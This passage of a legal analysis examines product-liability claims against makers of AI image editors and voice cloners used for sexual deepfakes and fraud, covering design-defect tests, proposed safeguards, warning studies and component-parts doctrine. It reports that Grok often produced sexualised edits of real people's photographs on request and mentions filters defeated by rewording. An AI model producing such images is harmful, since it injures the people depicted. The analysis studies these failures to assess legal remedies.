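The court held that a claimant can prove a design defect in either of two ways. One is a version of the risk-utility test, in which jurors weigh how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users. Once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The court placed this burden on makers because they hold most of the technical evidence. That reasoning applies strongly to an image service, because only its operator knows how often its filters fail.

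The other way is the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. The New Jersey instruction gives the example of a bicycle whose brakes do not hold. According to another standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the claimant does not have to show an alternative design, and the maker cannot defend itself with expert evidence about risks and benefits. The judge must first decide whether ordinary people can form minimum safety expectations about the product in the circumstances. Two rulings collected in the California instruction help a depicted person, because they hold that the maker must anticipate some misuse and that a product's "users" include anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable.

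The company will answer that its tool did what the man who typed the request expected. Her lawyer can reply that ordinary people expect a general-purpose photo editor to refuse to undress a stranger, and that jurors can judge this without technical training. This argument is plausible for a mainstream chatbot but weak for an app that advertises nudification, because nobody expects such an app to refuse. Twerski and Henderson object that the test leaves the outcome to the "jury's whim" and could make a company pay even when no safer design existed. Their objection has some force here because public expectations of AI are still forming and probably shift with each scandal.

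| Test | What the claimant must prove | How the company can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement, followed in most states | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and the product was not reasonably safe without it | The alternative was infeasible, too expensive or too damaging to lawful uses |
| Texas statute | A safer alternative design existed, and the defect caused a personal injury, property damage or death | As above |
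| California, risk-benefit | The design caused her injury | The company must itself prove that the benefits outweigh the risks |
| California, consumer expectations | The tool was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and this was a substantial factor in her harm | Ordinary consumers have no such expectation; evidence about costs and benefits is no defence |

The choice of state could therefore decide a case. Baldocchi, in *Defective by Design*, notes that St. Clair filed her design-defect claim against xAI in New York, where the claimant must show that the product was not reasonably safe and the jury weighs its usefulness against its dangers. xAI then sued her in Texas, alleging that X's user agreement barred her from suing in New York. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to pause the transfer of a woman's suit over Grok to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't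 Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). The law of the state where a case began usually still applies after a transfer, but it may not if the court moves the case to enforce a contract clause about where to sue. The proposed class action that Law360 covers has so far stayed in California.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a claimant has to show that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. She does not have to identify an alternative design. A better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect, though evidence about feasible safeguards will help her show what people could expect. EU rules on nudification tools, covered in a later section, also refer to "reasonable and adequate" safety measures.

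### When no safer version exists

The Restatement's test has an awkward result for an app that only undresses people in photographs. Removing that function would leave nothing, so the claimant may struggle to describe a safer version of the same product. Twerski and Henderson defend this result, arguing that courts should ask whether a maker could have improved a product and leave others to decide whether a whole category of products does more harm than good. They write that American courts have never imposed liability on a whole category.

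New Jersey has a narrow exception that seems to fit nudification apps closely. A company there can normally defend itself by showing that no practical alternative design existed. It loses this defence if the judge finds, on clear and convincing evidence, that the product is egregiously unsafe, has little or no usefulness, and either carries risks its users would not recognise or could seriously injure other people. An operator would point to adults who use the app to undress photographs of themselves for fun or money, which is a real use but a small one compared with the harm to strangers.

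Elsewhere, a claimant can define the product more broadly, as an image editor with a missing safeguard. An editor that refuses to undress people is then a safer version of it. The operator will say that such an editor is a different product. A good reason to reject that argument is that it would give the most dangerous tools more protection than general-purpose ones.

### Five safeguards a claimant could propose

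Claimants have begun to argue that companies could have offered a safer design. The ABA Journal describes a suit that accuses X of design defects and of negligently failing to use standard safety measures. To win on that theory, claimants need evidence that particular measures work at a tolerable cost. Most of the public evidence comes from companies' own tests or journalists' spot checks. The defendants hold the best data, which a court can order them to disclose.

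Before training a model, a developer can use software to find and remove pornography and known images of child abuse from the data, so that the model learns less about how to draw naked or sexualised bodies. Stability AI removed much of the adult material from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, then loosened the filter within weeks after users complained that the model drew people badly. Artists and medical illustrators have lawful reasons to want accurate bodies, and any loss of accuracy affects every user. The strongest recent evidence that filtering works comes from language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports that a language model trained on data without material about biological weapons resisted later attempts to teach it the subject far better than models with safeguards added after training. The filtering took little computation compared with the training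 itself. It is uncertain whether image models would respond as well, because they can learn about bodies from many innocent pictures.

Developers also choose what to add to their training data. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a proposed class action alleging that xAI reuses Grok's abusive outputs as training material. If the claimant proves this, her lawyers can propose excluding those outputs from training as an unusually cheap alternative design.

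A deployer can refuse sexual edits of uploaded photographs of real people. Software checks whether the upload appears to show a real person and whether the request would undress or sexualise them, and declines if both are true. It does not need to identify the person. Early in 2026, Reuters reporters asked Grok for sexualised edits of photographs of themselves and colleagues, and Grok often complied. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same kinds of request. Such a comparison is good evidence that a safer design was feasible, much like the evidence about competing loaders in Barker's case. It doesn't give a failure rate, because a few reporters can try only a small number of requests.

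The main lawful use that the safer version would block is adults requesting sexual images of themselves. Baldocchi cites the detection company Copyleaks, which believes that the wave of Grok images began with adult performers making such requests. A service could let these people prove that they are the person in the photograph, but it would have to collect sensitive data about them. The safer version would also sometimes refuse a swimwear retailer or someone restoring an old beach photograph.

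A deployer can check the finished picture before showing it to the user. This catches harmful results from requests that looked innocent, but it takes more computing power and slightly delays every image. OpenAI reported in its 2025 system card for Sora 2, a video generator, that its combined safeguards stopped more than 95 percent of test attempts at sexual content and wrongly refused fewer than 5 percent of acceptable requests. OpenAI chose the test requests, and real users behave differently. Even so, the figures make it hard for a large company to say that effective screening is impossible. Automated checks can also misclassify a breastfeeding guide or a classical nude as pornography, and a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to be depicted.

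Checking the output helps less with cloned voices, because a fraudulent call can sound like a real one from an anxious relative. A better safeguard is for the service to make the speaker read out a new sentence before it copies the voice. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical check on consent. The other two had added such steps, so the safeguard is feasible. The drawback is that people can no longer clone the voice of a dead parent, or of a patient who has already lost the ability to speak, without a special procedure.

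A deployer can verify accounts by requiring, for example, a payment card or government identification. Verification does not stop a particular picture, but it makes bans harder to evade and users easier to find. The Grok episode is discouraging evidence about the weaker forms of verification. After the outcry, xAI said it had limited image editing to paying subscribers, among other changes. Baldocchi reports that the Associated Press then found that a free account in California could still produce nonconsensual images. This is stronger evidence about how xAI carried out the change than about verification itself. A paywall also does little to stop an abuser who is willing to pay, and verification shuts out people without the required card or documents.

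Finally, a deployer can keep records that connect each picture to an account. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues give the example of Synthesia, which strengthened its safeguards after people used its avatars for misinformation. The company keeps a record of every video and adds a watermark showing where and how it was made. Storage is cheap, and users lose anonymity but no functionality. The benefit is harder to establish, because records help only after the harm unless the prospect of exposure deters people, and nobody appears to have measured how much it does. Many Grok users posted their requests publicly on X under their own account names. Most of those names may have been pseudonyms, but the episode suggests that fear of discovery does little to restrain some people.

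Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a claimant from using safeguards that a company added after her injury to prove a defect, so that companies are not afraid to make improvements. The rule does allow her to use them to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes this. xAI's announced changes could therefore discourage it from arguing that nothing could be done.

### A worked example with invented figures

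Suppose a service makes 10 million edits a month. Of these, 1,000 are abusive, and each causes $20,000 of harm, for a monthly total of $20 million. The company could install a filter that stops 80 percent of the abusive edits. It would cost $100,000 a month to run and would wrongly refuse 50,000 lawful edits, each worth $2 to the person who wanted it.

| Monthly effect of the filter | Calculation | Amount |
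|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | 1,000 × 80% × $20,000 | $16,000,000 |
| Running cost | | $100,000 |
| Lawful edits lost | 50,000 × $2 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $100,000 + $100,000 | $200,000 |

The filter prevents $80 of harm for every dollar it costs. It would break even if it stopped only 1 percent of the abuse, or ten pictures a month, because ten pictures cause $200,000 of harm, which equals the filter's monthly cost. Under Hand's formula, leaving the filter out looks unreasonable because the burden of the precaution is far smaller than the loss it would prevent.

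The filter wrongly refuses only about one lawful edit in 200, and people can usually rephrase the request or use another program. The company's best statistic is that these wrong refusals outnumber the abusive edits stopped by more than 60 to 1. But each lost edit would have to be worth more than $318 to reverse the result.

The $20,000 figure is the least certain, because nobody can price humiliation precisely. But it could be far too high without changing the result, since the filter breaks even at $250 of harm per abusive picture. Legislators have chosen much higher sums. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that the US Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims collect $150,000 to $250,000 from people who knowingly make or share such fakes, according to Baldocchi. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that companies behind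 nudification services face fines of $500,000 in Minnesota. Lawmakers set such sums partly to deter, so a jury should not treat them as measurements of harm.

The result also depends on the share of edits that are abusive, which is only one in 10,000 in the example. The complaint described by the ABA Journal alleges that between 41 and 65 percent of the images counted contained sexualised content, though many of those may have shown consenting adults or invented people. If even one in 1,000 edits were abusive, the harm averted in the example would be ten times higher, while the cost would stay about the same.

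Some of the people the filter stops will go to another service. If half of all those stopped succeeded there, the filter would prevent $8 million of harm instead of $16 million, which is still 40 times its cost.

Even if the total is favourable, a claimant must also show that the missing filter caused her own injury, which generally means that the filter would probably have stopped the picture of her. A filter that stops 80 percent of such pictures supports that inference. A filter that stopped 1 percent would be worth installing on these figures, but 99 of every 100 victims would have suffered the same harm anyway. The break-even point therefore helps a regulator deciding whether to require a safeguard more than it helps an individual in court.

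### What changes for an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model has much less information and control after release, and several inputs in the example change.

| Input | Hosted service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits and abusive share | The company can count both | The developer can only estimate them from downloads and reports |
| Effectiveness | 80 percent for the imagined filter | Much lower for a separate filter, which people need not use; probably higher for filtered training data |
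| Running cost | $100,000 a month | Almost nothing after release, but a larger cost before it for filtering and testing |
| Lawful uses lost | 50,000 refused edits | A weaker model for every user, with no way to grant exceptions |
| Later improvements | The company can update the service for everyone | Old copies stay in circulation |

Suppose that a filter supplied with the model stops only 5 percent of the same 1,000 abusive edits, because most abusers run the model without it. It would still prevent $1 million of harm a month, so it would pass the cost comparison if it still cost $200,000. But it would have protected only one victim in 20, so most claimants could not prove that its absence caused their injuries. They would do better to challenge the developer's choices about training data, which affect every copy of the model.

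A claimant might also argue that the safer design was to keep the model on the developer's own servers. That would restore every safeguard in the hosted example, but it would remove benefits people value in open models, such as private use, independent research and freedom from a supplier's prices. A court could easily decide that a hosted service is a different product, for the reasons Twerski and Henderson give against condemning whole categories of product. The argument is stronger against a developer that released a model after its own tests showed that it readily produced sexual images of real people.

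Twerski and Henderson report that most courts do not hold a seller responsible for information that was unavailable at the time of sale. A company that runs a hosted service supplies its product anew every day, so it has to keep up with better filters. But a court would judge a model published for download in 2022 by what was feasible then, even if someone used it to make the fake in 2026.

### Should an untraceable sexual deepfake tool count as defective?

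Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want courts to adopt a more definite rule, under which a generative tool is defective if it lets users create sexual deepfakes of real people anonymously, immediately and untraceably. They compare such a tool to a handgun that has no safety catch and is marketed to children.

Their rule has two parts, traceability and nonidentifiability. Traceability means the company must be able to connect a sexual deepfake to its creator, through a watermark, an IP address, a registered account or, at the strictest, government identification. Nonidentifiability means the company must limit the use of a real person's likeness in sexual images, for example by letting users make such images only from text, not from an uploaded photograph. The duties depend on context, so someone who wants a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair could stay anonymous.

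A company that adopted these safeguards would not be liable even if a deepfake hurt someone, but one that did not could have to pay compensation or give up profits. The article says those profits could be measured as either the money the company saved by omitting the safeguards or everything it earned from the unsafe product. In the invented example, the company would save only $100,000 a month, far less than the harm, while its whole profit might be enormous. The article calls giving up profits an extreme remedy, and a court would probably want proof of knowing misconduct before ordering the company to give up the larger sum.

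The proposal gives companies a clear target, which the ordinary risk-utility test does not. Its weak point is how its two requirements fit together. At one point the authors write that a sexual image should be traceable, should not show an identifiable person, "or possibly both". If traceability alone is enough, a company could lawfully supply a nude picture of a real woman as long as it recorded who had asked for it. She would then know whom to sue, but that person might be a teenager with no money, which is the authors' own objection to suing users.

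Their answer is that traceability works mainly by deterrence, because even a small obstacle can discourage people who act on impulse. This is believable for the schoolchildren who make many sexual deepfakes with little thought, but less convincing for a determined stalker or a commercial pornographer. Refusing to make the picture protects the woman in all these cases, so a court should treat refusal as the main alternative design and traceability as a supplement.

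Putting refusal first also reduces the privacy problem, because a company that refuses all sexual edits of real people has little need to keep a named archive of them. A log of who made which sexual picture would be dangerous if it leaked, and more so if the company had checked users' identities. It would also cover people who had done nothing wrong, such as a couple who edited their own photographs. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues acknowledge that tracing could discourage creativity, and suggest using it only for pictures of real people, though the company would still have to analyse every picture to identify those. Short retention periods and disclosure only under a court order would limit the remaining risk.

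The ban on uploads protects private people well, because a model usually can't draw a private person's face until someone supplies a photograph. But a model may already have learned a film star's face from its training data and be able to draw her from her name. To protect famous people, a company also needs to check names in requests and faces in results.

The proposal covers only sexual images, which limits its effect on satire. Some satire is sexual, however. The parody in *Hustler v. Falwell* joked about a preacher having sex with his mother, and the Supreme Court protected it. A company could allow such satire by refusing to generate realistic nudes of real people but permitting obvious cartoons. This rule would still block some legitimate satire, but the satirist could draw it by hand or use other software.

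The weakness of tracing technology is a more serious objection. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues concede that watermarks are not foolproof, but reply that an imperfect mark still deters casual users. The later section on marking and labelling covers how reliable the marks are. The company's own log survives even if a picture loses its mark, but somebody must still match the picture to the log entry, and an IP address identifies only an internet connection, which a whole household or school may share. A victim would usually need a court order to learn even that much. If the person who made the picture also sent it round a classroom, asking around may identify him sooner.

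The authors suggest that the developer of an open model could satisfy its duty by publishing under a licence that forbids people to remove the safeguards, and that courts could hold anyone who removed them liable instead. They add that altering code takes skill, which is itself an obstacle. But Hawkins and colleagues found that many users ignored the hosting sites' bans on sexual images of real people and could adapt a model in minutes. Adding a licence takes a developer almost no effort, so courts should give it little weight unless the developer also filtered its data and acted on reports of violations.

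The proposal does least about political deepfakes. The authors accept that a design claim would probably fail there, partly on First Amendment grounds and partly because no court is likely to find that a developer owes a duty of care to democracy. They hope that safeguards companies install against sexual deepfakes will also make political ones easier to expose. Traceability might do this if a company applied it to every realistic picture of a real person. A nudity filter would not, since a faked video of a senator taking a bribe contains no nudity. Wider tracing would also record the people who make lawful political jokes, and the Supreme Court has protected anonymous political writing since *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* in 1995. A rule that is reasonable for sexual images could therefore be unconstitutional for political ones, even if the same model produces both.

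## Testing the warnings: who had to be told what

Besides attacking a tool's design, a claimant can argue that the company should have warned somebody about the tool. For most sexual deepfakes, this claim is harder to make than a design claim, even though a warning is easy to add, because the user already knows that the picture is fake. Warning claims work better when the uninformed party was a business that could have used the information, such as an app company that licensed a model without knowing what it could produce.

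### What the claimant has to prove

Under section 2(c) of the Third Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant must also prove causation, meaning that somebody would have acted differently after a proper warning. Some states help the claimant by presuming that people follow adequate warnings, but the company can rebut that presumption with evidence that a particular user would have ignored one.

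*Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), an asbestos case decided by the Supreme Court of California, sets out the state's duty to warn. A seller must warn of risks it knew about or could have discovered from available scientific knowledge. Under strict liability, the claimant must show that a warning was feasible and that its absence caused her injury. In negligence, she must also show that a prudent seller would have given one. Every company in the chain of distribution has this duty, so a model developer does not avoid it just because another firm's name is on the app.

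Twerski and Henderson now want claimants to propose a "reasonable alternative warning", much as they must propose a reasonable alternative design, according to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship. Drafting such a warning is useful for a lawyer with a deepfake case, whether or not courts adopt the idea. For example, most users of a nudification app already know that it can undress people in photographs, so warning them of this would add nothing.

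Sellers generally need not warn of obvious dangers, partly because people who see needless warnings learn to ignore the important ones. A USENIX article on nudification reports that 19 of the 20 websites studied focused explicitly on undressing women or on the nude female form. Users who pay such a site don't need a warning about what it does. The rule defeats only the warning claim, though, and an obvious danger can still be a design defect.

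### Four possible audiences

The company that licenses a model may have the most to learn from a warning. It might license the model to make advertising pictures without realising that the model will also undress people in uploaded photographs. Once the company knows, it can add a filter.

Warnings can also help careless end users. A teenager may not know that a sexual fake of a classmate can count as child sexual abuse material, and a small business may assume that its subscription includes permission to copy an actor's voice. Neither wants to hurt anyone, so a short notice at upload could stop them.

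A malicious end user can learn from a notice only about the danger to himself, such as that he is committing a crime or that the service keeps records. In ordinary product cases, warning the user often protects bystanders too, because a driver who learns that his brakes are faulty doesn't want to hit anybody. That reasoning doesn't apply when the user wants to cause the harm.

The depicted person could do little with a warning, and the developer does not know who she is. A warning is more useful to someone who receives a call in a cloned voice. A grandmother who knows that software can imitate her grandson can hang up and ring him back, but a developer can hardly reach her except through public advertising. Labels for viewers, which a later section covers, deal with part of this problem.

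### Do on-screen warnings stop people?

The best evidence about malicious users comes from studies of people looking for illegal or abusive images. These studies tested websites and search engines, not image generators.

In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) tested warnings in the situation closest to the deepfake problem. They ran a men's fitness website with advertisements for a fake pornography site, which promised free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. They randomly assigned the 528 people who clicked on the advertisements to three groups. One group went straight to the fake site's landing page. The others first saw a full-screen warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, either as plain text or with an animation in which the police arrest a man for it. Sixty percent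 of the group that saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 43 percent of those who saw the text and 38 percent of those who saw the animation. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant.

The visitors did not know they were in an experiment, so their behaviour was probably natural. But the experiment measured whether they clicked "enter", not whether they would upload a picture. The warning also concerned minors, so some people may have left because they feared finding illegal material, not because they had planned to share any. The researchers could not confirm anyone's age or see whether those who left went to another site. In an earlier trial by the same team, 73 percent of unwarned men tried to enter a fake site for "barely legal" pornography, compared with 50 percent of those who saw a warning. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website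 that rates crime-prevention programmes, classes such warnings as effective.

The warnings may be effective enough to justify requiring them, but the same numbers make it harder for a claimant to prove her case. As with a missing filter, she normally has to show that the warning would probably have prevented her own injury. If 60 of every 100 people go ahead without a warning and 38 do after the animated one, the warning stops 22 of the 60, or 37 percent. The text warning stopped 28 percent, and the warnings in the earlier trial stopped just under a third. On these figures, the man who made her picture would probably have gone ahead anyway. She would need evidence about him in particular, such as messages showing that he deleted the picture as soon as he learned it was illegal.

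Larger studies have found smaller or less certain effects on searching. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined a warning that Google revised in February 2025. The old version mostly told people how to report abuse material, while the new one stressed the consequences of looking for it and linked to therapy services. The study compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries with about 372,000 in five countries where Google showed no such warning. After the change, the share of sessions with a repeat search was 3.8 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison countries. Only 0.73 percent of sessions included a click on a link to help. Three of the paper's authors work at Google. Because the study compares two warnings, it cannot show how much better a warning is than none.

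*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine warning messages on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, where software hides users' identities. Over 140 days, more than 3 million searches triggered a warning. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73 percent before the new messages to 15.67 percent afterwards, and messages about harm to children worked best. The rate of banned searches did not detectably change. The wording explains only part of the rise in clicks, because the researchers had also redesigned the page and even the neutral message drew clicks 12.17 percent of the time.

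A warning and chatbot on Pornhub in Britain was much less successful at sending people to help. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) counted about 2.8 million displays, 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the support website. Searches for abuse material fell during the project, but the researchers had no data from before the warning began. People's own accounts are more encouraging, though they may overstate the effect. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports a survey of over 6,000 people searching for such material, in which three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it.

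It is uncertain how far this applies to a man who wants a nude picture of a colleague. He may not think of himself as an offender, so learning that he is committing a crime could surprise him more. He also has a particular victim in mind, which may make him more determined.

### Why a warning does not excuse a bad design

Even a clear warning that the user has read may not protect a company that could have removed the danger. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a man who saw a prominent label against mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing someone into the air. He mounted it anyway, and the tyre exploded, leaving him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that the maker should have used a safer design that other manufacturers had adopted. At oral argument in the Texas Supreme Court (*Uniroyal v. Martinez*, 1996),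 the maker's lawyer called this "an obvious misuse of the tire". In 1998 the court upheld the verdict against the maker. It followed the Third Restatement's position that a seller should adopt a reasonable safer design instead of relying on a warning that leaves a significant risk.

Many image services have terms of use that forbid sexual pictures of real people. A company that relies on those terms has a weaker argument than the tyre maker had, because the man with the tyre at least had his own safety as a reason to follow the warning. A rule against misuse does not replace an effective filter that the company could have installed at a reasonable cost. Similarly, according to the preamble to the EU's Product Liability Directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

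### Warning one company and relying on it to protect others

Sellers often cannot reach the people at risk and have to depend on another business to warn them. American courts have developed several defences for such sellers, but use the defences' names inconsistently.

The learned-intermediary doctrine lets a drug company warn the doctor instead of the patient. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a woman died after taking an antibiotic that could cause a fatal blood disorder. The maker had warned doctors but still lost, because the jury could find that its heavy promotion had cancelled out the warnings. The doctrine makes sense because a doctor examines the patient, owes her a professional duty and decides whether the drug is worth the risk. An app company has no relationship with the woman in an uploaded photograph and usually makes no individual decision about her, so a developer would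 have a weak argument that warning the app company was enough.

Under the sophisticated-user doctrine, a seller need not warn trained people about dangers generally known in their trade. The leading California case is *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), in which a certified air-conditioning technician sued over exposure to a common refrigerant. He lost because technicians generally knew, or should have known, about the danger, regardless of what he knew himself. A developer could use this defence against an app company that claims it did not know image editors could undress people, especially after the publicity about Grok in early 2026. The depicted person has no such training, so the defence does not concern what she knew.

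The bulk-supplier doctrine protects sellers of raw materials. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued a company that had supplied silicone compounds to the implant maker. The court held that such a supplier owes consumers no duty to warn if the material is not inherently dangerous, the buyer is sophisticated, the buyer substantially changes the material, and the supplier has only a limited role in making the final product.

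An open-weight model that another company heavily retrains might meet those conditions. A model that runs on the developer's own servers probably would not, because the developer generates every picture itself and an app that only adds a menu has not substantially changed the model. A court might also decide that a model is inherently dangerous if it readily makes sexual images of real people.

*Webb* offers developers a more promising defence, California's sophisticated-intermediary doctrine. Special Electric brokered sales of a particularly toxic asbestos to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. William Webb, a warehouse worker, handled Johns-Manville pipe that had no warning label and developed a fatal cancer. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn a buyer that knew so much about asbestos.

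The court held that a supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or know that the buyer is, or should be, aware of the specific danger. The buyer's knowledge alone was not enough, because the supplier must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned people directly. The American Law Institute explains that the evidence did not establish that Special Electric had actually and reasonably relied on Johns-Manville. One of Special Electric's brokers had claimed that this type of asbestos was "safer" than others.

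A maker of ski bindings succeeded with a similar defence in *Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990). It had told a rental shop that its bindings did not work with certain boots, and had taught the shop how to recognise and treat those boots. It had no practical way to reach individual skiers.

### Model cards and licences as warnings

A model card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. A licence sets the conditions on which others may use the model. Either can include a warning to app companies, but licences often contain only prohibitions. An app company that reads "You may not create sexual images of real people" learns what its contract forbids, but not that the model will undress the people in most uploaded photographs unless somebody adds a filter. A better warning would state the failure rate, how the developer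 measured it and which safeguard the app company needs to add.

The test in *Webb* needs some adapting for AI-generated media, because William Webb could have used the missing information to protect himself, for example by wearing a respirator. A depicted person is safer only if the app company has the information and acts on it. A court should therefore ask whether the developer could reasonably expect the app company to install a safeguard, rather than to pass on a warning.

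That expectation would be unreasonable if, for example, the app advertised that it undresses women, it earned most of its money from sexual edits, victims had complained to the developer, or the developer's logs showed thousands of requests for such edits. *Webb* supports giving these facts weight, because the court said a supplier cannot ignore signs that a buyer may fail to warn, and that a buyer may have a financial reason to stay silent. For an extremely dangerous product, the supplier may have to ask about the buyer's practices. A developer could do this by requiring evidence of a working filter before granting access.

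The developer's own ability to act also matters. A developer that processes every request on its servers could often block the picture itself, so having warned the app company is a poor excuse. The developer of an open-weight model can do little after release except update the model card, but it also knows almost nothing about the people who download the model, which makes relying on them harder to justify.

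### Warning people after release

Developers often learn about a danger only after release. Section 10 of the Third Restatement requires a warning after sale if a reasonable seller would give one. This duty applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk and can identify and reach people who probably don't know about it and could act on a warning. The risk must also be great enough to justify the effort of warning them. Not every state has adopted this duty.

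Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers cannot test a model before release and then ignore what users do with it. She relies partly on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests by analogy that the maker of an image generator may have to warn people or add safeguards once it learns that users are fine-tuning the model on child sexual abuse material.

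The analogy is weak for warnings. *DeVries* is a maritime case about products that require the dangerous part, and it applies only if the maker has no reason to think users will realise the danger. An image model does not need abuse material to work, and the people who add it know what they are doing. Sharkey's alternative, building safeguards, is more convincing. Section 10 is more useful for licensees, because the developer knows who they are. If the developer discovers that a simple change of wording defeats its nudity filter, it can email every app company that day.

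### False assurances of safety

Falsely denying a risk is different from not mentioning it. If a company advertises that its tool cannot make sexual images of real people, and its own tests show that it can, consumer-protection law may apply. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the states have similar statutes. A regulator generally has to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. It does not have to prove that a truthful statement would have stopped a particular abuser, which is the hardest thing for a claimant to prove.

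These laws mainly protect customers, however, and the depicted person is usually not one. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, lets private claimants sue only if the unfair practice cost them money or property. Lawyers can plead both failure to warn and consumer-protection violations when the facts allow it. Product Law Perspective describes a Californian lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide, in which his parents accuse a chatbot company of failure to warn and of breaking the Unfair Competition Law. State attorneys general can also bring consumer-protection cases, and a later section examines the Virginia and Oregon suits over Grok.

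### A cloned voice in a call centre

Suppose a developer licenses a voice-cloning model to a company that makes call-centre software. One of the software company's customers, posing as a debt collector, uploads a minute of a young man's voice from social media. The customer then uses the cloned voice to phone his grandmother and ask for bail money, and she sends $10,000.

The software company needed the information because it can check who opens an account, confirm that the speaker consents before it copies a voice, and notice when an account starts phoning hundreds of elderly people. A warning to the fraudster would achieve nothing, and the developer has never heard of the young man or his grandmother. The warning claim against the developer therefore depends on its dealings with the software company.

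| What happened between the two companies | Likely effect on the developer's defence |
|---|---|
| The model card explained that the model copies any voice from a minute of audio without checking consent. The software company agreed to add a check and showed that it worked. | Strong. The developer had good reason to rely on the software company. |
| The licence said only that users must obey the law. | Weak, unless the developer knew that the software company already understood the danger and had reason to rely on it. |
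| The model card was thorough, but the software company said it would skip the check because it slowed down sign-ups. | Very weak. The developer knew that its warning had failed. |
| The check worked at first, but banks later told the developer about frauds through this software, and it did nothing. | Strong for calls before the reports, weak for calls after them. |
| The developer's sales staff falsely said that the model blocked fraud by itself. | Very weak. The developer had discouraged the software company from adding a check, and may also have deceived its customer. |

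The grandmother must still prove causation. If the developer gave no proper warning, it may argue that the software company would have ignored one anyway. Emails in which the software company dismissed earlier safety advice would support that argument. But if the developer had seen those emails, it could no longer say that it reasonably relied on the software company.

The economic loss rule could still defeat her negligence claim, whatever the model card said. If she gets past that rule, she can also argue that the developer should have built the consent check into its own service, and a thorough model card is not a defense to that claim.

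## Dividing responsibility between the model developer and the companies that build on its model

In the call-centre example, the developer and the software company could each have checked that the young man had agreed to have his voice copied. Courts have long dealt with similar cases, in which one firm makes an engine or a switch and another builds it into a machine that hurts someone.

### The component-parts rule

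Under Section 5 of the Third Restatement, the supplier of a component is liable for harm from the finished product if a defect in the component caused the harm. The supplier of a sound component is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and that integration caused the defect that did the harm. Otherwise, the claimant has to sue the company that built the finished product.

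The facts of the Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) resemble those of a case in which someone switched off a model's safety filter. Davis, a factory worker, reached into a metal press, which crushed his hand when a colleague restarted the line. Komatsu had fitted the press with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the machine when anything breaks it. Another company had designed the line to the factory's specifications, and its layout put a robot in the path of the beam, so the line could run only with the curtain off. Davis's own expert criticised the line, not the press by itself. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court then asked Tennessee's highest court whether the state had a component-parts rule. The court adopted the rule in section 5 without deciding who should win.

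Courts limit parts suppliers' liability because a supplier would otherwise have to hire experts to check every customer's product. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products liability* gives the example of a screw maker, which cannot know the risks of every toy and air conditioner that contains its screws. This reasoning fits image model developers poorly, because they know that most apps built on an image editor will edit pictures of people. A developer that runs the model on its own servers also handles every request.

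A supplier is always liable for its own defective part, so the claimant can most simply argue that the model on its own fails the design tests because it undresses strangers on its default settings. The developer will reply that it sold an unfinished part and expected app companies to add a filter. That reply is fair when apps need very different filters, as a medical illustrator and a children's game do, but weak when almost every app needs the same safeguard. Hardly any lawful app needs to undress strangers, so almost every app needs a safeguard against it.

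California limits the supplier's protection further. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a standard jury instruction, quotes *Ramos v. Brenntag* (2016), in which a foundry worker blamed his lung disease on metals and minerals that he had used as their suppliers intended. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the component-parts rule because the materials themselves had allegedly hurt him, not a finished product that contained them. The same argument could be made against a model developer when another firm's app adds only a simple interface, since the model itself produces the harmful picture.

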